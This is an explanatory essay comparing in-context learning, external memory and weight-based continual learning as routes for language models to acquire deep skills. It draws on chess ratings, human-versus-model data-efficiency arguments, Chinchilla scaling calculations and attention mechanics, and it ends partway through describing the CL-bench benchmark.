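# Learning new deep skills from little data: in-context learning, external memory and continual learning compared

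## Deep and shallow skills, and where a model can store what it learns

Large language models are programs that predict text, and they underlie chatbots and software agents such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model gains almost all of its abilities during training, which happens before any customer uses it and requires enormous amounts of data. Afterwards, the model can still learn from what a user gives it or from notes it kept from earlier work. Researchers disagree about how far such learning can go, and in particular whether it could ever make a model expert at something its training left out.

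The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long contexts and good notes can stand in for further training in most practical work. Vladimir Nesov, a long-standing contributor to the forum LessWrong, disagreed in a comment in early 2026, using chess as an example. Nesov argued that a model can learn the rules of chess from its prompt, but cannot learn from its prompt to play at the level of the best humans, given about as much data as they had. The condition about data matters because people reach a given standard with far less practice than models need (they have better "sample efficiency"). Nesov cared more about two other cases than about chess. One is a research project that develops its own specialised theory as it goes, where a useful assistant would have to become fluent in that theory. The other is tacit know-how that nobody can usefully write down.

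The essay's author disagreed. He replied that Claude will play an invented game to some extent if given the written rules and a few sample games. If it writes down its mistakes and the reasons for them, a fresh copy that reads those notes will play better. The two claims are compatible, because playing somewhat better than a beginner is far from mastery. Whether enough notes would ever lead to mastery is an open question.

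### How developers train a model, and what it does in use

A neural network turns an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, and a large model has many billions of them. Everything the model has learned before a conversation starts is stored in its weights.

Text enters the network as tokens, each often a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each token passes through a fixed stack of layers and each layer can draw on what it computed for earlier tokens. The model stores those earlier results as keys and values in the KV cache, which serves as its working memory during a session.

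The context window is the text and other input the model can take into account at one time. It includes the user's question, any accompanying documents, and the model's own reasoning so far. A window of a million tokens, a common size for leading models in early 2026, can hold several long novels.

Training starts with pretraining. The developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of text and has it predict each next token. After each batch, the developer adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions, a procedure called gradient descent. The model learns things like grammar and geography because they help it predict the text, without anyone explicitly teaching it either one.

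Fine-tuning continues training on smaller, more selective data, such as legal documents or worked answers to questions. To save money, engineers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts instead of examples. The model tries a task, a scoring rule rates the attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. When a program can check the result, as with a numerical answer or a software test, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

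When training ends, the developer normally freezes the weights and serves the same ones to every customer. A frozen model can still change its behaviour in response to material in its context window, which is called in-context learning. It can also use external memory: notes, records or skill files stored outside the model until a program loads them into the context.

### What makes a skill deep

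A shallow skill is one that a model can pick up from instructions, examples or notes by recombining what it already knows. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives the example of a note that a company prefers the model to communicate in German. A model that already speaks German needs only that note. A deep skill is fluent competence that normally takes long practice and that no one can get by looking up instructions. Nesov used the term for what a model lacks when it is "mostly looking things up" with the skills it already has. He saw no fundamental difference between searching a long context and searching the web.

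Chess shows the difference between a shallow skill, following the rules, and a deep one, playing well. The hobbyist leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* measures both. In its mid-November 2026 table, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, chose a legal move on the first attempt 99.7% of the time and had a rating of 1,072 after 62 games. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon chose a legal move 99.8% of the time and had a rating of 2,243. The two models follow the rules about equally well, but their ratings differ by more than 1,100 points, a gap at which the weaker player hardly ever wins or draws. Carbon's rating is based on only 13 games and could be wrong by 200 points in either direction. The site converts it to about 2,130 on the scale used by FIDE, the international chess federation, where the strongest grandmasters are rated around 2,800.

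Very little of this strength can have come from a prompt. The Spectator pointed out, in an article on games between language models, that millions of chess games are available online, and the models have presumably trained on them. Almost all the games in the article began with the Sicilian Defence, about which people have written a great deal, and the models made their serious errors later. Training data also seems to matter more than general ability. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) described how GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played well although nobody had designed it for games. It still has a rating of 1,643 on the leaderboard, far above GPT-5.2, which is better at nearly everything else. The most likely reason is that the two models were trained on different data.

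Gains in chess strength have come with new weights. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports a large gain between the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 generations. *ChessArena* (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and brought its play close to that of much larger reasoning models. Its other main result was that none of the 13 models tested could beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates a human amateur. That result is now out of date, since twenty entries on the November leaderboard rate above Maia-1100.

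Chess is therefore a good illustration but a poor test, because a model that plays well may have learned nothing from its prompt, and one that plays badly may have trained on few games. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) partly addresses this by using 100 positions that appear in no other source. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, started each game with six random moves, had a chess engine of randomly chosen strength play on, and kept positions where the engine had missed the single best move. When the benchmark came out in December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40% of the positions, while the two best of five human players solved 75% of a sample of 20. The benchmark shows how well training carries over to new chess positions, but a test of learning from the prompt would need a game as rich as chess that is new to every model.

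Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like learning algorithms, draws a related distinction between keeping track of information and building new knowledge. He complains that people discussing AI memory tend to treat the problem as losing track of things, and so propose longer contexts or better scratchpads. His examples of building new knowledge are the way a brain changes over twenty years in a career and the way AlphaZero changed over its games against itself. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, started from random weights and reached superhuman strength, and Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* predicts that programs of its kind would beat any frontier language model at chess. Byrnes argues that no system of notes would let a fifteen-year-old skip the two decades it takes to become a world expert.

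One of his illustrations is a man from 30,000 BC who is given a database of a thousand textbooks and told to invent a cheaper laser rangefinder. The man looks up a rule about eye safety. It mentions pulsed lasers, beam diameter and diffuse reflection, and the explanation of each term uses others he doesn't know. He would need years of study before he could use the database. An engineer who has done that study still finds the same safety manual useful as a reference.

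Nesov's distinction differs slightly from Byrnes's. A player could meet Nesov's standard by mastering chess from other people's games. Byrnes also requires the learner to work out things that nobody has shown it, and he doubts that a model with fixed weights could do so. Both deny that access to the right text amounts to competence.

Some critics find the boundary arbitrary. One reader told Byrnes that a system which keeps acquiring facts, files them and uses them is learning in the ordinary sense of the word, and that he had narrowed the idea without justifying it. The same reader thought Byrnes underrated written knowledge, since textbooks usually explain how facts connect. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests that people may have to build expertise into long-term memory only because they can hold about ten things in mind at once, and that a mind with room for a million might not need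 to. This objection is strong for jobs where the difficulty lies in knowing enough about one employer or codebase. It is weaker for chess, because a player can hold all the rules in mind and still be a beginner.

No agreed test separates deep skills from shallow ones, and many skills mix the two. Four features can serve as a rough guide.

The first criterion is that the skill must be new relative to the model's training, because a model can appear to learn what it already knew. Byrnes applies this criterion strictly. When a reader pointed to programming tasks that take a person eight hours in an unfamiliar codebase, he answered that someone who had read billions of lines of code could do them without learning anything new. Similarly, people can picture a pink fuzzy microphone falling out of a helicopter without having to learn anything first.

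The number of interdependent concepts also matters. A preference for German doesn't depend on other concepts, so a model can act on it at once. Understanding the eye-safety rule requires a dozen other ideas, most of which depend on one another.

A third sign is fluency without lookup. Strong players see a good move before they can justify it, and they keep much of their strength when they have little time to think. This sign is awkward to apply to language models because they read so fast. *Prosaic Continual Learning* estimates that a person reads perhaps ten words a second and a model on the order of 100,000, so a model reading its own notes may be closer to recalling something than to consulting a manual. A fairer test is whether the model still performs well on problems that its notes do not cover.

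Last, a deep skill supports learning further skills. Someone who has learned algebra can go on to calculus, which a sheet of solved equations alone would not allow. This is probably the hardest of the four to fake, and it takes the longest to measure.

### Continual learning and the places where it can happen

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience during use, ideally without the loss of earlier abilities. This definition excludes improvement that comes from replacing one model with another. When Google replaced Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 3, the new model played chess better, but no running copy of the old one had learned anything. Some writers treat the whole line of models, together with its developers, as one slow learner that improves with each release. That is a reasonable way to describe a company, but it is little help in judging whether an assistant can get better at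 a job while doing it.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) sorts the parts of a system in use that could change into the model, its context (which the survey defines to include both instructions and long-term memory), its tools, and the architecture that connects them. It helps to count the memory store separately from the context window, because a store can hold far more than the model reads at once.

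| Place | What changes | Example | After the session ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The network's own numbers, or an added LoRA adapter | Training on last month's work | The change stays, and may damage older abilities |
| Context window | The text in front of the model | A user's correction halfway through a task | The change disappears unless something saves it |
| Memory store | Notes and records outside the model | A file of lessons from past projects | The change stays, but helps only if the right note comes back |
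| Surrounding program | The code that calls the model and orders its steps | A new rule to run tests before submitting work | The change stays until someone rewrites the code |
| Tools | Programs that the model can call | A script that the model wrote for a recurring chore | The change stays, and a faulty tool keeps doing harm |

Many existing systems leave the weights unchanged. The survey lists Agent Workflow Memory, which saves reusable routines from past web tasks, as one that changes its memory and tool selection but not its model. These routines, like tool outputs and anything else the surrounding program passes on, still have to reach the model through the context window. For deep skills, the five places therefore reduce largely to two: what the weights contain, and what a model with those weights can do with the text it reads. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests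 that the two may differ in kind, because learning in the weights could reshape the model's computation and form new abstractions.

Persistence and forgetting are separate matters, although people often confuse them. A change fails to persist when the system returns to its earlier state. This happens when a chatbot starts a new conversation with an empty context, though its older abilities remain intact. Forgetting happens when new learning overwrites old, and researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when training on something new destroys earlier abilities. Careless fine-tuning causes forgetting even though the changes it makes persist. A change can be useful without being permanent. A single session that ran for the months of a research project would give the model most of the benefit of a permanent change, even if someone deleted the session at the end.

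Both problems can arise within the context window alone. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*, treat in-context learning as a form of continual learning and study how well models retain tasks that arrive one after another, with no change to the weights. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* describes how networks that learn only from their input can forget an earlier task as later ones arrive. The researchers trained networks to find learning procedures that resist this forgetting. On Split-MNIST, a standard benchmark in which images of handwritten digits arrive as a series of separate tasks, those procedures outperformed hand-designed ones without revisiting old examples.

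## How much data people and models need

Nesov's claim about chess came with the condition that the model get about as much data as the best human players had. How strict that condition is depends on what counts as data. In some comparisons people are a million times more efficient than models, and in others the two are roughly equal, largely because the comparisons measure different things.

### Three ways to count

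A learner's total data is everything it takes in from a blank start until the test. This includes all of a language model's pretraining. A person's total starts at birth, or earlier if evolution counts as a kind of training.

The marginal amount is the extra data needed to add one skill to a learner that already has many. A programmer who knows four languages can pick up a fifth in weeks. For a model, the marginal amount is the fine-tuning data or practice a developer must supply after pretraining. This figure matters most for deep skills, but good measurements of it are scarce.

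Another measure includes only the examples a learner needs within a session, which for a model are those in its context window. Models do well on this measure. A current model will often pick up an invented notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming library after reading its documentation once, and few people could do better. But most of these skills are shallow, so they are weak evidence about deep skills such as mastery of chess.

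Many of the most dramatic comparisons set one learner's total against another's marginal amount.

### Patel's comparison

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2026, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that the gap is real and very large. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over the roughly 100,000 waking hours before adulthood, that comes to about 200 million words. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio therefore lies somewhere between 50,000 and a million or more, and Patel calls it close to a millionfold. (Words and tokens are slightly different units, but the difference is tiny beside a ratio of that size.)

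Comparing the total data that a frontier model and an eighteen-year-old have learned from is fair but incomplete, because the two don't end up with the same knowledge. The model can answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry and Portuguese grammar, and few if any eighteen-year-olds can do all three. The model needed some of its extra data to acquire that breadth.

Patel's driving example compares a marginal amount of data for a person with something closer to a total for driverless cars. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Waymo's cars have covered about 200 million miles, which at 30 miles an hour is nearly 7 million hours, or more than 300,000 times the teenager's practice. Patel tries to correct for the mismatch by adding the teenager's first 16 years of life, and he still finds that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data. That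 may be too high for Waymo, whose hours on the road are only about 70 times the roughly 90,000 waking hours in 16 years. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance software on, which would bring the factor to over 3,000. Neither figure properly measures training data, since companies learn little from most uneventful miles and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated ones.

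In his robot example, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while models trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still can't use the same machines for complex, open-ended work. This comparison has a similar weakness, because those few hours come on top of a lifetime of using hands. It is still useful, because if a person can do useful work through the robot, the hardware can't be what is holding the model back.

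Patel also claims that models need more marginal data than people do. He writes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but even a pretrained model needs at least hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill, and then hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task. His evidence is the job listings of Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply such data, and the billions of dollars the industry earns. This evidence shows what developers find worth buying, which could be far more than the minimum a model needs. If the claim is right, it matters more for deep skills than the comparison of total data does, because what a person learned in childhood can't explain the difference.

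### Would a much larger model need less data?

One explanation for the gap is that the brain is larger than current models. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, while Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters (another name for weights). Larger models learn more from each token. If one synapse is roughly equivalent to one parameter, a model 20 times larger might learn as efficiently as a person.

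Patel rejects this explanation on the basis of a scaling law, an equation that predicts how well a model will do from its size and its training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the equation in 2022 to more than 400 training runs. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team trained according to its findings:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no one can predict text perfectly. The second term is what a limited number of parameters adds to the loss, and the third is what limited data adds.

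The original paper rounded its constants to E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reports more precise values, including α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, found in comments the DeepMind team left in the original paper's source files.

The argument starts from a model whose developer has split a fixed computing budget in the best way between parameters and tokens. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, an approximation that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes as common, so the budget fixes the product of N and D. Making the model 1% larger then means using about 1% less data. The larger model reduces the size penalty by α% of its value, and the lost data raises the data penalty by β% of its value. At the best split these two changes cancel:

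α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the same condition using calculus. Under this condition, the size penalty is β/α, or 0.84, times the data penalty, so they add up to 1.84 times the data penalty.

Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large. The size penalty vanishes, so the data penalty can grow to 1.84 times its old value without changing the loss. The data penalty changes slowly with the amount of data, since D is raised only to the power 0.2849. The amount of data can therefore shrink by this factor:

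(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.84^(1/0.2849) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds the result to about 10. The budget cancels out of the calculation, so the result is the same for small and large models. Patel estimates the brain's size advantage at only 20 times, and a model that much larger would save a little more than a factor of four. He estimates that people are thousands to millions of times as efficient as models, and concludes that people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether".

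He also claims that other constants would not change the nature of the result, and later work supports him. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart and found that the DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, reduce the saving to 7.1. The correction has a larger effect on the implied best split, which falls from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, the ratio the team used for Chinchilla.

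A more serious criticism is that the equation has the wrong form. It adds the two penalties separately, as if the value of extra data did not depend on the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this assumption produces errors at the extremes, where a model is very large for its data or very small for it. They raised the sum of the two penalties to a power k, which their main fits put between 0.31 and 0.45:

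L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

Patel's argument still holds. Equal loss requires an equal sum inside the brackets, as before, so the same derivation works with the new exponents, which give savings of between 2.6 and 8.6 times. When the researchers fitted the older equation to the same training runs, its exponents gave savings of between about 4 and 14 times.

The result depends on starting from the best split. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a given training budget. Developers often train small models on far more data than that, because small models are cheap to run. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, and most of its remaining penalty comes from its small size. The Chinchilla constants give a saving of about 80 times for that model,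 and the corrected constants give about 165 times. Size could therefore explain a good part of the gap between people and small models. It would explain less of the gap for the largest models, which are much closer to the best split if Patel's guess of 5 trillion parameters is about right.

The equation also has a limited scope. The largest models used to fit it had about 16 billion parameters, so applying it to infinitely large models goes far beyond the evidence. It predicts average performance on text, and a model could improve at chess or medicine at a different rate. It also assumes fresh data, whereas a learner with little data would go over the same material repeatedly. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a version that allows for repetition, but criticises it for assuming that further training never makes predictions on new text worse, which in practice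 it can. Most importantly, the equation describes one family of learning methods, so while it is good evidence that making current models bigger won't close the gap, it doesn't show what a different method could do.

### What people bring to a new task

Others think most of the gap disappears in a fair comparison. A person learning something new already knows about objects, space, causes and other people's intentions. These assumptions, which researchers call priors, rule out most possibilities before the person sees the first example. A network that starts from random weights has to learn them along with the task.

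Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how much priors matter. They built a simple game in which the player must take a key to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry monster, and told players nothing about the goal. They then made versions that hid or disrupted particular clues without changing the game's underlying structure or the shortest route. A separate group of 120 people played each version.

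| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replaced the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textures hid which surfaces were solid | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of the monster | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the textures, and no two platforms looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
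| Decoy blocks hid where the objects were | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues about objects hidden together | 20 | 40 |

The last row probably understates the difficulty. Many people gave up, the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25, and play stopped after 30 minutes. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the route.

In a smaller game, the team compared people with a reinforcement learning program. People needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 when new textures removed the clues. The program needed about 4 million either way, because it had no priors about the pictures. Removing the clues cut the human advantage from about 1,300 times to about 600. Even in the hardest version of the larger game, someone pressing keys at the same rate for 20 minutes would make only about 60,000 presses. The experiment shows that visual priors account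 for a large part of human speed, though another large part remains unexplained. It can't show what a person with no priors would do, because players of that version still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left.

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) takes the opposite approach, using a program with built-in, human-like assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals. The program learns Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people do. This supports the idea that priors are important, but because the program isn't a deep learning system, it doesn't show that a neural network could acquire those priors from little data.

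Some human priors may come from evolution, which could count as a very long pretraining run. Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network. A frontier model takes up terabytes, and he puts the genome at 3 gigabytes. The genome is actually about 0.75 gigabytes (three billion base pairs at two bits each), which strengthens his point. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning itself happens within a lifetime. Goals can make a big difference. For example, adding a reward for novelty helped reinforcement learning programs beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a common Atari benchmark, including some where earlier programs had almost never found a reward.

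Another prior comes from the senses. A child learns what a dog is by seeing and touching one, before learning the word. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that the human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, twelve years of waking life would provide about 15 times as much information as 40 trillion tokens of text. Patel estimates far less for all sensory input up to adulthood, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The estimates differ so much because most of what the eye sees stays the same from one moment to the next, and nobody knows how much of it to discount.

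Byrnes and Patel both answer that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes includes people who are both deaf and blind, and estimates that vision makes up more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain. If intelligence depended on the amount of that data, losing nearly all of it should have an enormous effect. This is a strong reply to the argument from quantity, but a weaker one to the idea that experience of any kind provides priors, since a blind child still handles objects and moves through space.

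Byrnes accepts that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons with all of Waymo's data is unfair. He says a fair comparison would give a learning program the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by 30 hours in a real car. He argues that no existing program could then drive as well as a person, because otherwise someone would have built self-driving cars that way, which would have been much easier. His opponent replied that the resulting model might be too large for a car's computer. Tesla's current hardware has room for about 32 billion parameters, and the brain has thousands of times as many synapses. The opponent gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, but agreed that a few ideas are still missing for learning the way people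 do.

### Whether imagined practice counts

He had in mind a successor to EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*. EfficientZero plays each Atari game for the equivalent of only two hours, while training a network to predict what will happen after each action. Before it moves, it uses the network to search possible futures, and it then trains itself to prefer the moves the search favoured. One of the team's main improvements was to compare each predicted situation with the one that actually followed. This gives the program hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step, whereas a game score provides only one.

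Across 26 games, EfficientZero's median score was 109% of the human score and its mean was 194%. It beat people at 14 of the games, and the mean is high because it far exceeded them at some. An earlier program, DQN, needed 500 times as much play to reach a similar level. If only real play counts as data, EfficientZero needs roughly as much data as a person to learn games like these. It does so by doing far more computation for each minute of play.

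The choice of measure matters even more for AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the program played 44 million training games of chess, 24 million of shogi (Japanese chess) and 21 million of Go. Ye and colleagues use the 21 million figure, without saying that it is for Go, and calculate that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to match it. At the same rate, the chess games would take about 24,000 years. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a leading chess engine, after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps, or perhaps 19 million games.

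AlphaZero learned from no human games. Its designers gave it the rules, and it generated all its training data by playing against itself. The amount of data it used is zero if only outside examples count, 44 million if each game counts, and roughly 3 trillion if each simulation counts, since it ran 800 simulations before every move.

Byrnes thinks the number of games still matters, even if the program plays them internally. He imagines a version of AlphaZero that needs only 100 real games to work out the rules and simulates the other 40 million (his rounding). That would be interesting, he says, but the 40 million would remain an important fact about how the program learns. He adds that a person playing chess in their head pays little attention to anything else. Imagined practice therefore uses up some of a person's limited hours. Someone who imagined a complete game every minute, eight hours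 a day for twenty years, would play about 3.5 million games, less than a tenth of AlphaZero's total.

The brain might rehearse without conscious effort. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) suggests that people may use a mental model of a task to train their faster, more automatic responses, possibly during dreams or quiet moments. Another participant in the discussion asked Byrnes whether such rehearsal could be unconscious and run orders of magnitude faster than real experience. Byrnes found this implausible but didn't explain why there.

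Which count to use depends on the purpose. Including imagined practice on both sides is reasonable for understanding how brains differ from current programs. Leaving it out is better for judging whether a model could learn a new skill when real data is scarce, because a developer can buy more computation but may not be able to get more data. Chess suits the second approach unusually well because its rules are enough to generate unlimited practice games, each with a reliable result. The research project Nesov had in mind would not offer that, so its model would first have to learn, from a small number of real results, to predict how further experiments would turn out.

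## Learning inside the context window

A model with frozen weights can learn during a session only by processing the tokens in its context window. Models come closest to human sample efficiency when they learn this way. By September 2026, the best models could work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than typical human testers. But people learn those games in minutes, far less time than it takes to master chess. Models also still often overlook or misapply what they read in long technical documents.

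### How a transformer uses earlier tokens

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers (8,192 of them in Meta's Llama 3 70B), and every layer updates that list. Each layer also multiplies the list by fixed tables of weights to produce three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. The query represents the kind of information to look for in earlier text. The key represents the kind of information the token can provide to later tokens, and the value holds the information those tokens receive if their queries match the key.

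To process a new token, the layer multiplies its query by the key of each earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products. A high total means a good match. The layer then converts the totals into shares that add up to one, and uses the shares to mix the values:

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here q is the new token's query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the number of entries in the query. Because of the exponential, a key that matches slightly better can get a much larger share. The layer adds the output to the token's list of numbers, processes the list further and passes it to the next layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each runs 64 of these matching operations, called attention heads, in parallel.

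Suppose a prompt defines a ~ b as "a squared minus b" and later contains the problem 5 ~ 3. When the model reaches the second ~, an attention head's query can match keys from the definition, which lets the head retrieve the corresponding values. Later layers can combine these values with the 5 and the 3 without any change to the weights.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they don't change as the text grows. The model can therefore reuse them from the KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. Whatever the model has learned during the session is in that cache, or in the text from which it could rebuild the cache.

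### Theories of in-context learning

This arithmetic doesn't explain why a model gets better at a task after seeing a few examples. The best understood mechanism is a kind of copying, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). One attention head adds a record of the previous token to each token. A head in a later layer uses these records to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and makes that token more likely to come next. If a story has mentioned an invented character called Velm Torrad, the two heads will predict "Torrad" the next time "Velm" appears.

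Olsson and colleagues found that these "induction heads" form early in training, during the same short period when models become much better at using earlier text. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the heads showed that most of the in-context learning depended on them. For larger models, of up to 13 billion parameters, the evidence was mainly that the two changes happened together. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, switched off heads in 12 language models and found that learning from examples depended mostly on a different type of head. These heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite word", and mattered most in the larger models. Many had been induction heads earlier in training. Copying is therefore part of in-context learning, but probably not the main part in large models.

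Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) proposed a more general account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Most documents keep to one subject and style, so a model that works out which ones it is reading will predict the rest better. Examples in a prompt can serve the same purpose, as evidence about which of the many tasks in the training data the user wants:

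p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The sum runs over the possible tasks, and each example changes how probable each task is. The team proved that this works for text produced by a mixture of simple statistical processes, and small networks trained on such text behaved as predicted.

Evidence from large models is indirect and mixed. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct labels in example prompts with random ones, and 12 models, including GPT-3, did almost as well as before, as we would expect if the examples mainly identify a task the model already knows. But *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei and colleagues, 2023) found that large models will follow examples with swapped labels, for instance by calling a favourable film review negative, while small models keep to the labels'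 usual meanings. Large models therefore learn something from the examples themselves. If the Bayesian account is mostly right, in-context learning selects and combines abilities already in the weights from training, which is close to the definition of a shallow skill.

A third account has the model running a learning procedure of its own. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed how this could work in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). Suppose the prompt contains N pairs of inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, and the task is to find a table of weights W such that y = Wx. If a developer started from W = 0 and took one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, the result would be:

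W = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ

The prediction for a new input x would then be:

Wx = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

Linear attention is a simplified form of attention without the exponential, so its output is Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q). If the keys are the inputs xᵢ, the values are the outputs yᵢ multiplied by η/N, and the query is x, the two formulas are identical. The layer therefore gives the same prediction as a newly trained W, although none of the transformer's weights have changed. The researchers also trained small linear-attention networks on such problems, and a single layer learned to do almost exactly this. Deeper networks behaved as if they were taking several steps.

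The result proves that a network with fixed weights can carry out a learning algorithm. It doesn't show that large language models do so, since they use the exponential and train on ordinary text. *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B and found that the two behaved differently. For example, the order of the examples affected what the model learned in context, but it doesn't affect a gradient step taken over all the examples at once. Even if large models do run something like gradient descent internally, the result covers only fitting a straight line, which is a much smaller task than learning chess.

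### What the cache stores, and what it costs

The cache holds far more detail about each token than the weights do. Patel works out the difference for Llama 3 70B in a footnote to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. His figure of 320 KB of cache per token follows from the model's design. Its 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values in each layer, each key or value is 128 numbers long, and each number takes 2 bytes:

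80 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

The model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each. Dividing their total size by the roughly 15 trillion training tokens gives 0.075 bits of weight capacity per token. A token in context gets about 35 million times as much storage as a training token.

These figures are capacities, and the difference in what the model learns must be far smaller. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. Nearly all of the 2.6 million bits that the cache uses per token must therefore hold a processed version of the text, arranged for retrieval by later queries. The weights divide their capacity unevenly, storing a lot about facts that appear in thousands of documents and almost nothing about most individual sentences.

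Detailed storage helps a model learn from few examples because nobody knows in advance which details will matter. If a user mentions once that a certain valve must be shut before the pump starts, the remark stays in the cache, and a query hundreds of pages later can still match it. Training, by contrast, has to fit each new fact into weights that also hold everything else, so developers keep each weight update small, and a model usually needs to see a fact many times to learn it.

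A long context takes a lot of memory. At 320 KB per token, the cache outgrows the model's 140 GB of weights after about 430,000 tokens, and a million tokens would need 328 GB. Each session needs its own cache, though all users share one set of weights. Reading also slows down as the context grows, because the model has to match every new token against all the earlier ones. Engineers have reduced these demands with sparse attention, which matches each token against only some of the others, and with methods that compress the cache. Patel doubts that the architecture is the main obstacle to learning on the job.

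He thinks an ever-growing cache is the wrong way to store experience. People compress what they learn, and he argues that this helps them generalise. He points to rare people who can recall tables of random numbers years later but have trouble with abstractions and metaphors. These cases are weak evidence about language models, because a model can work out a general principle in its reasoning while the details are still in the cache. A stronger argument is that a growing cache needs more and more memory and compute, which applies even if the cache doesn't harm abstraction.

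### Learning from a document: CL-bench

Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University released CL-bench in February 2026 to measure how well models learn from material in the prompt. Experts wrote 500 contexts, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. A context might contain the legal system of a fictional country, the manual for a new product or the results of an experiment. To keep the material new, the experts invented it, altered real facts, or took it from obscure or very recent sources. A model that attempted the tasks without the contexts solved fewer than 1% of them.

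The benchmark has 1,899 tasks, and about half of them build on earlier tasks in the same conversation. The average input is 10,400 tokens, about 1% of a million-token window. Each task has an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, and GPT-5.1 judges whether an answer meets them. An answer must meet every criterion to count as correct.

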